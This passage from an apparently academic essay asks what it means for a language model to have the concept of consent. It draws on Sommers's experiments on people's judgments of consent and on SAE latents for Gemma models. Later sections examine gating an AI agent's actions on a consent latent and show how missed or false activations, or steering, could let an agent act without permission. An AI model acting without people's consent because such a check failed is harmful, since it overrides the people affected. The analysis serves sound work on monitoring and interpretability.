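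Some of these differences are only in the level of detail. Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm for the two pairs, which has a variable for the first equality and computes the rest in one step. A network that uses both equalities also fits this simpler account, so a realist can accept both accounts. The pattern theorist needs accounts that make different claims about the same parts and still pass every test. Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms for XOR, from a network with six hidden neurons, come closest so far.

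## What each view implies for saying a model has the concept of consent

Saying that a model has the concept of consent may mean that it behaves well, that it has a certain internal part, or that its concept of consent matches people's. The three views of features differ mainly about the internal part. Whether the model's concept matches people's is a separate problem, because people disagree with one another about what consent is.

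### What people mean by consent

On the standard account in philosophy and law, people consent to something only if they agree to it "knowingly, competently, and freely". A lie removes the knowledge, extreme drunkenness removes the competence, and a threat removes the freedom. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, tested whether the American public thinks of consent this way.

In one of her stories, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank falsely tells her he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. On the standard account Ellen didn't consent, but participants gave her consent an average rating of 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 12% gave a rating below 50. They still rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100. The average consent rating was 67 when a surgeon lied about whether insurance would pay for an operation, and 82 when police officers lied about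 what they were searching for.

Participants considered more than whether someone had said yes. In another experiment, a woman agreed to sex either because a man lied about being married or because he threatened to reveal her secret. Consent ratings averaged 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, although people in a pilot test had judged the two about equally wrong. Some lies also lowered the ratings much more than others. The average was only 26 when a man pretended to be his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend.

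Sommers thinks people judge consent by asking whether a lie changes the nature of the act. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students to help them learn, and he doesn't much mind which part of his body the professor examines. Participants thought a lie about whether the students would learn anything mattered more to him than a lie about the body part. But they saw less consent when the professor promised to examine his abdomen and examined his ears instead.

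This explanation needs a way to identify the nature of an act without already knowing what people think about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two linguistic tests of how people think about actions. The "by" test predicted judgments of consent, but the "basically doing" test didn't.

The public's concept of consent differs from the philosophers', and members of the public also disagree among themselves. Across the studies in *Commonsense Consent*, between one-eighth and one-half of participants rejected the majority's view that a deceived person can give real consent.

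### Four claims in one sentence

In ordinary English, a child has the concept of consent if the child can tell when someone has consented. "The concept" here is one that people share, and nobody is counting items in the child's head. An interpretability researcher who says the same of a model, after finding a latent, usually does mean an item inside it. "The" then works as it does in "the key to this door", which implies that there is a key and that there is only one. In logical notation, with $C(x)$ for "$x$ is a unit that stands for consent", this is

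$$\exists x\,\big(C(x) \wedge \forall y\,(C(y) \rightarrow y = x)\big)$$

The sentence can therefore express any of four claims.

- Competence: the model handles questions about consent well.
- Existence: the model has at least one internal unit for consent.
- Uniqueness: it has exactly one.
- Match: that unit applies to the same cases as our own concept.

Being competent with the concept of consent, having a unit that tracks consent and using that unit are different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A model could be competent without having any unit for consent, just as a chess program can choose a move without any component that represents the reason for it. A model could also have a unit that tracks consent and not use it. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, when discussing their latents for deception, that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually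 lying are different.

We can test competence without looking inside the model. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated one of Sommers's experiments, with eight language models answering as 202 invented people. In the scenario, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and a shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. Arbel ran each trial in a fresh session so that a model's answer to one version couldn't influence its answer to the other.

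| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, according to the models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Importance to the customer, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| Importance to the customer, according to the models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Like people, the models rated the lie about points as mattering more but taking away less consent, and seven of the eight showed this pattern for consent. But the difference between their two consent ratings was a third as large as people's, and both ratings were much lower. These low ratings are errors if the model is meant to predict what a jury will think, but they are correct on the standard account, which holds that both lies defeat consent. Sommers published her results years before developers trained these models, so some of the agreement with people could also be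 memorized.

### Consent latents in published dictionaries

Evidence that a model has the concept of consent usually starts with a latent and its label. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring published dictionaries, lists a latent for "references to permission and authorization in various contexts" in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the larger Gemma-2-27B, it labels one latent "consent and consensual topics" and another "seeking or granting permission". These dictionaries are for different models, so they aren't an example of one latent splitting into two.

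Language models write these labels, and the labels can mislead. A second label for the consent latent in Gemma-2-27B describes it as detecting the root "consens", as in "consensual" and "non-consensual". Neuronpedia also has a latent from another dictionary for Gemma-2-2B whose label mentions the concept of consent in legal and health contexts. The ten tokens that this latent most strongly promotes through its direct effect on the output include "Cons", "Kons", "Constellation" and "consum", but not "consent". Later layers might use the latent in other ways, but this evidence fits a latent for a spelling at least as well as one for a concept. A latent for consent in an older Gemma model, also on Neuronpedia, promotes "consensus" slightly more than "consent".

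Beckmann and Queloz propose stricter conditions for comparing a feature with a human concept. The feature should respond to the same thing under many descriptions, and respond most strongly to that thing alone. It should also help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds at relevant tasks. Finally, there should be a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. A latent for the word "consent", like one that Neuronpedia lists for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, doesn't meet the first condition, because it wouldn't respond to a description of a patient who nods and rolls up a sleeve for an injection.

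### One latent for permission, or four

In this invented case, Ana and Ben study the same layer of the same model. Ana's narrow dictionary has a single latent for permission, which is active when a text says that somebody has agreed to something. Ben's wider dictionary has four latents in its place, for agreement to medical treatment, to sex, to a contract and to the use of personal data.

Suppose that the activation for each kind of agreement is a shared direction $p$ plus a direction $c_i$ for that kind, that all these directions are perpendicular and of length one, and that the four kinds are equally common. Ben's latents then point along $p + c_1$, $p + c_2$ and so on. If Ana's SAE has only one latent for all this, and we ignore offsets, its best direction is

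$$p + \tfrac{1}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

Ana's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with each of Ben's four latents, while any two of Ben's have a similarity of 0.5. Ana's latent reproduces 62.5% of the squared length of each activation, and Ben's reproduce all of it. Ben can work out how active Ana's latent is from his own, but Ana can't tell from hers which kind of agreement a text describes.

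The dictionaries also differ on new kinds of agreement. Suppose a text about a landlord letting a tenant keep a dog gives the activation $p + c_5$. Ana's latent gets 80% of its usual reading, so it is probably active. Each of Ben's four latents gets half its usual reading, which is also what it gets from texts about the other three latents' kinds. If only the right latent is to be active on those texts, the threshold for being active must be above half the usual reading, so none of the four is active on the landlord text.

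Everyone can accept these facts about the two dictionaries. The three views differ over what the facts imply about the model.

| Claim | Realism: true if | Pattern view: true if | Strong deflationism: true if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The model judges varied new cases well by a stated standard | The same | The same |
| Existence | One of the network's own variables carries consent | A latent for consent helps to shorten a description of the network | Never literally, though it can be a useful summary |
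| Uniqueness | Exactly one variable does so | One latent does so, given a dictionary, data and a purpose | One entry in the analyst's list has that label |
| Match | The variable separates cases as our concept does | The latent follows a stated group's judgments closely enough for the purpose | The label is a good guide to how that group would sort the cases |

### What would settle the question for a realist

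For a realist, Ana and Ben disagree if each claims to have listed the network's variables. They could find out who is right by copying part of the model's activations from one text into another. In the first text a patient has refused an operation, and in the second a website visitor has agreed to tracking. They copy the activations' component along $p$ from the second text into the first and ask the model whether the surgeon may operate.

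If later layers read one general variable, the model should now answer yes. If they read medical agreement separately, along $p + c_1$ and with a threshold like Ben's, the copied component gives only half the usual reading and the answer should stay the same. Four kinds of agreement allow twelve such swaps from one kind to another. Ana's account predicts that all twelve will change the answer, while Ben's predicts that none will. If only four did, for example because medical and sexual consent share one variable and contracts and data share another, both accounts would be wrong.

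Ana and Ben would have to try several candidates for $p$, because activations alone don't determine where a general direction ends and the specific ones begin. If the network had a general variable as well as four specific ones, a realist could still call the general variable "the" concept of consent, as long as changing it had the same effect in every domain.

The claim that a model has a general variable for consent is harder to refute. Ben's dictionary has no general consent latent, but a wide dictionary can lose one through splitting or absorption even when the network uses the general variable. Searching the labels can also miss a relevant latent. Neuronpedia has one whose label describes sexual violence without mentioning consent, although "consent" is the token it promotes most. A realist should give up the claim only if the model handles consent well and researchers still find no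 variable that carries it after trying a wide range of interventions.

### When two analysts can both be right

A pattern theorist can say that Ana and Ben are both right. When the four kinds are equally common, Ben needs two more bits than Ana to specify the kind each time someone agrees to something, but those bits let him reproduce the activation exactly. Ana's description is better for someone who only wants to know whether anybody agreed, and Ben's is better for someone who needs to treat medical records and website data differently.

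The claim that either latent is a real pattern would still be false if that latent saved no bits on new texts. And if an untrained copy of the model had an equally good latent, the pattern would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about consent.

A pattern theorist should object to "the concept of consent" because it implies there is only one. Ana's dictionary has one latent for consent, but that is a fact about her dictionary. The pattern theorist would accept a stronger claim if a single latent gave the best description for every purpose, and the swaps could provide some of the evidence. If Ana and Ben predict different results from those swaps, they do disagree, and at most one of them is right about that experiment.

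A strong deflationist compares Ana and Ben to two accountants who categorize a company's spending differently. One puts all travel under a single heading, while the other lists trains, flights and hotels separately. They can disagree about how much the company spent, but not about how many kinds of spending it really has. Similarly, Ana and Ben can disagree about what the model will do, but not about how many consent features it contains.

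It is therefore a weakness of the deflationist view that it needs no evidence to reject existence and uniqueness as claims about parts of the network. If one direction passed all twelve swaps, worked for landlords too, was found again with other tools and outperformed every serious rival, it would be hard to see what the deflationist was still denying. Someone could accept that the direction is real and still agree with Egan that "consent" is only our gloss on it.

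### Whose concept the unit would have to match

Sommers's stories suggest a way to test whether a model's concept of consent matches people's. The table compares her participants' ratings with two simpler rules: the standard account and one that counts any "yes" as consent. The last two rows come from a story about Sophia, who wants bunion surgery only if her insurance will pay for it.

| Case | Any "yes" counts | Standard account | Participants' average, 0 to 100 |
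|---|---|---|---|
| A man lies about being married | Consent | No consent | 76 |
| A man pretends to be his twin | Consent | No consent | 26 |
| A man threatens to reveal a secret | Consent | No consent | 31 |
| A surgeon lies to Sophia about her insurance, and she agrees | Consent | No consent | 42 |
| Sophia refuses, and the surgeon operates anyway | No consent | No consent | 8 |

A unit that is highly active in the first four cases and inactive in the fifth represents saying yes. A unit that is inactive in every case could fit the standard account, but it might also not respond to consent at all. To rule that out, we would need further cases in which agreement is informed, sober and free, and the unit is active. Only a unit with intermediate activity could match the public's concept, and even then it would match an average from which many people differ.

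A realist can hold that the unit has definite values in these cases whether or not those values match anyone's concept. All three views should therefore require anyone who claims a match to specify whose concept they mean. Ben's four latents also make the claim harder to state, because people might treat lies differently in contracts and in medicine, and each latent would then need its own test.

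### How often a latent misses its own concept

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent the rule "do not act without consent" and enforces it by letting the agent act only when a consent latent is active. The latent could be inactive when someone has consented, or active when nobody has.

Researchers long paid less attention to the first kind of failure, in which a latent is inactive on texts that should activate it. When Templeton and colleagues examined individual latents closely, they checked whether the concept was present when a latent was active and whether changing the latent had the expected effect. Neither check detects this failure. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that does. They collected 15 passages that activated a latent and had a language model write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new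 passages that activate it.

They studied a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that looked easiest to interpret missed at least half of the new passages. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these misses. When people compared passages that had failed to activate a latent with ones that had activated it, they judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable, and they gave the same verdict on 83% of real examples.

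Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. In the million-latent dictionaries, a typical latent in the test therefore missed about one in seven passages that closely resembled its own examples. Sensitivity also fell with width in the nested SAEs that researchers designed to avoid the problems of wide dictionaries.

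These figures may be too favourable for a consent latent. Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger because they were rare or needed more context than a short passage provides. A consent latent may need that context, since whether someone has consented often depends on what happened many sentences earlier.

Their test also measures whether a latent follows its own examples, not whether it covers a concept. Ben's medical latent could score perfectly and still miss every contract. A developer who wants to enforce a rule about consent needs a separate collection of texts, chosen without looking at the latent.

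### Active latents without consent

False activity is the more dangerous failure for this developer, because it lets the agent act when it shouldn't. For example, if the second label for the "consens" latent is right, the latent responds to "non-consensual" as well as "consensual", so it tracks the topic of consent rather than whether anyone gave it.

Consent is also a relation between people and an act. In one version of Sommers's story, Sophia agrees to an operation on her left ankle but refuses to let the surgeon treat the bunion on her right foot at the same time. The strength of one latent is a single number for each token, so it can't record who agreed to what. Other parts of the activation may do so, but a rule that checks only this latent ignores them.

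A developer could instead stop the agent whenever a latent for acting without permission is active. Low sensitivity would then matter most, because the danger would come from cases where the agent lacks permission but the latent fails to activate.

The result also depends on which dictionary the developer picks. In the notes to a newer collection, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google lists widths of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. Two companies could adopt the same rule for the same model and allow different actions. An agent could act on the landlord's permission under Ana's latent but not under Ben's four.

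### Latents compared with probes

A probe trained on texts with and without consent is the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent for detecting it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used SAE latents with ordinary probes in difficult conditions, such as few examples or some wrong labels. The probes that used latents sometimes did better on a particular data set, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

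The probe has an advantage because its training data include labels for the concept, while an SAE learns its directions without them. A single latent is at a further disadvantage, since the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested detected concepts better from five latents than from one.

A probe learns the judgments of whoever labelled its examples. If philosophers who accept the standard account label the texts, it will learn to treat Ellen as not having consented, and if members of the public do, it will probably learn the opposite. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the model itself separates consent from non-consent in either way. SAE latents are more useful for discovering distinctions that nobody thought to label, such as Ben's four kinds of agreement.

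### What happens when a developer steers with the latent

The developer might instead strengthen the consent latent, hoping to make the model more careful. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to steer two Gemma models towards chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training. SAE latents weren't competitive at steering, and they didn't do well at detecting concepts either.

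The choice of latent explains part of this poor result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that the latents that best describe the input often lack a clear effect on the output. When they kept only latents with a clear effect, steering worked two to three times better and was competitive with methods that use labelled examples. A developer who picked the Gemma-2-2B latent that promotes "Constellation", because its label mentions consent, would be mistakenly selecting it for the input it describes rather than for its effect on the output.

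Even a latent that strongly affects a model's behavior might not affect it in the way the developer wants. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz treat this as a misapplication of the concept. Similarly, if a latent stands for the fact that someone has agreed, strengthening it could lead a model to treat people as having agreed when they haven't, and so to break the rule more often. The developer wants the model to care whether people have consented, and a latent for consent may have little to do with whether the model cares.

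Realism could still be true, since the network could have a consent variable that current latents capture badly. A pattern theorist would recommend using several latents or a probe, and a deflationist would treat either as an instrument that needs calibration. Whatever their view, developers should test the rule on the agent's behaviour, including cases where consent is absent, has been withdrawn, or covers only part of what the agent plans to do.

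### A wording that all three could accept

People with different views of features can agree on a report of a measurement. That report should name the dictionary, because latents with similar labels can differ greatly. The Gemma-2-2B latent that promotes "Constellation" was active on 0.096% of tokens in a public text collection. A Gemma-2-9B latent for "consent", which Neuronpedia also connects with ethical approval, was active on 0.565% of tokens in the same collection, almost six times the share.

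With invented figures, a report about Ana's latent might read as follows.

One latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 8 was active on 88% of 1,000 hospital and website texts in which a person agreed to something, and on 9% of matching texts in which the person refused. It was active on 60% of texts in which a landlord gave permission. Lawyers decided what counted as agreement. Setting the latent to zero changed 35% of the model's answers about whether a person had agreed and 2% of its answers to unrelated questions. Four of five retrained dictionaries had a latent with a similar direction.

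A realist can add that the latent is probably an imperfect estimate of one of the model's variables. A pattern theorist can add that it is a real pattern in texts like these, and a deflationist can call it a handy summary of them. These additions concern what features are and don't change the figures. If the swaps between kinds of agreement also worked, Ana could report how many of the twelve succeeded, which would give readers more information about uniqueness than the word "the" does.

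A writer who only wants to say that the model is competent can leave out the latent and report the share of new cases in which the model agreed with lawyers about consent. Anyone who wants to use the latent needs the longer version. For example, a company that manages rented homes would learn from it that the latent misses 40% of the permissions landlords give.
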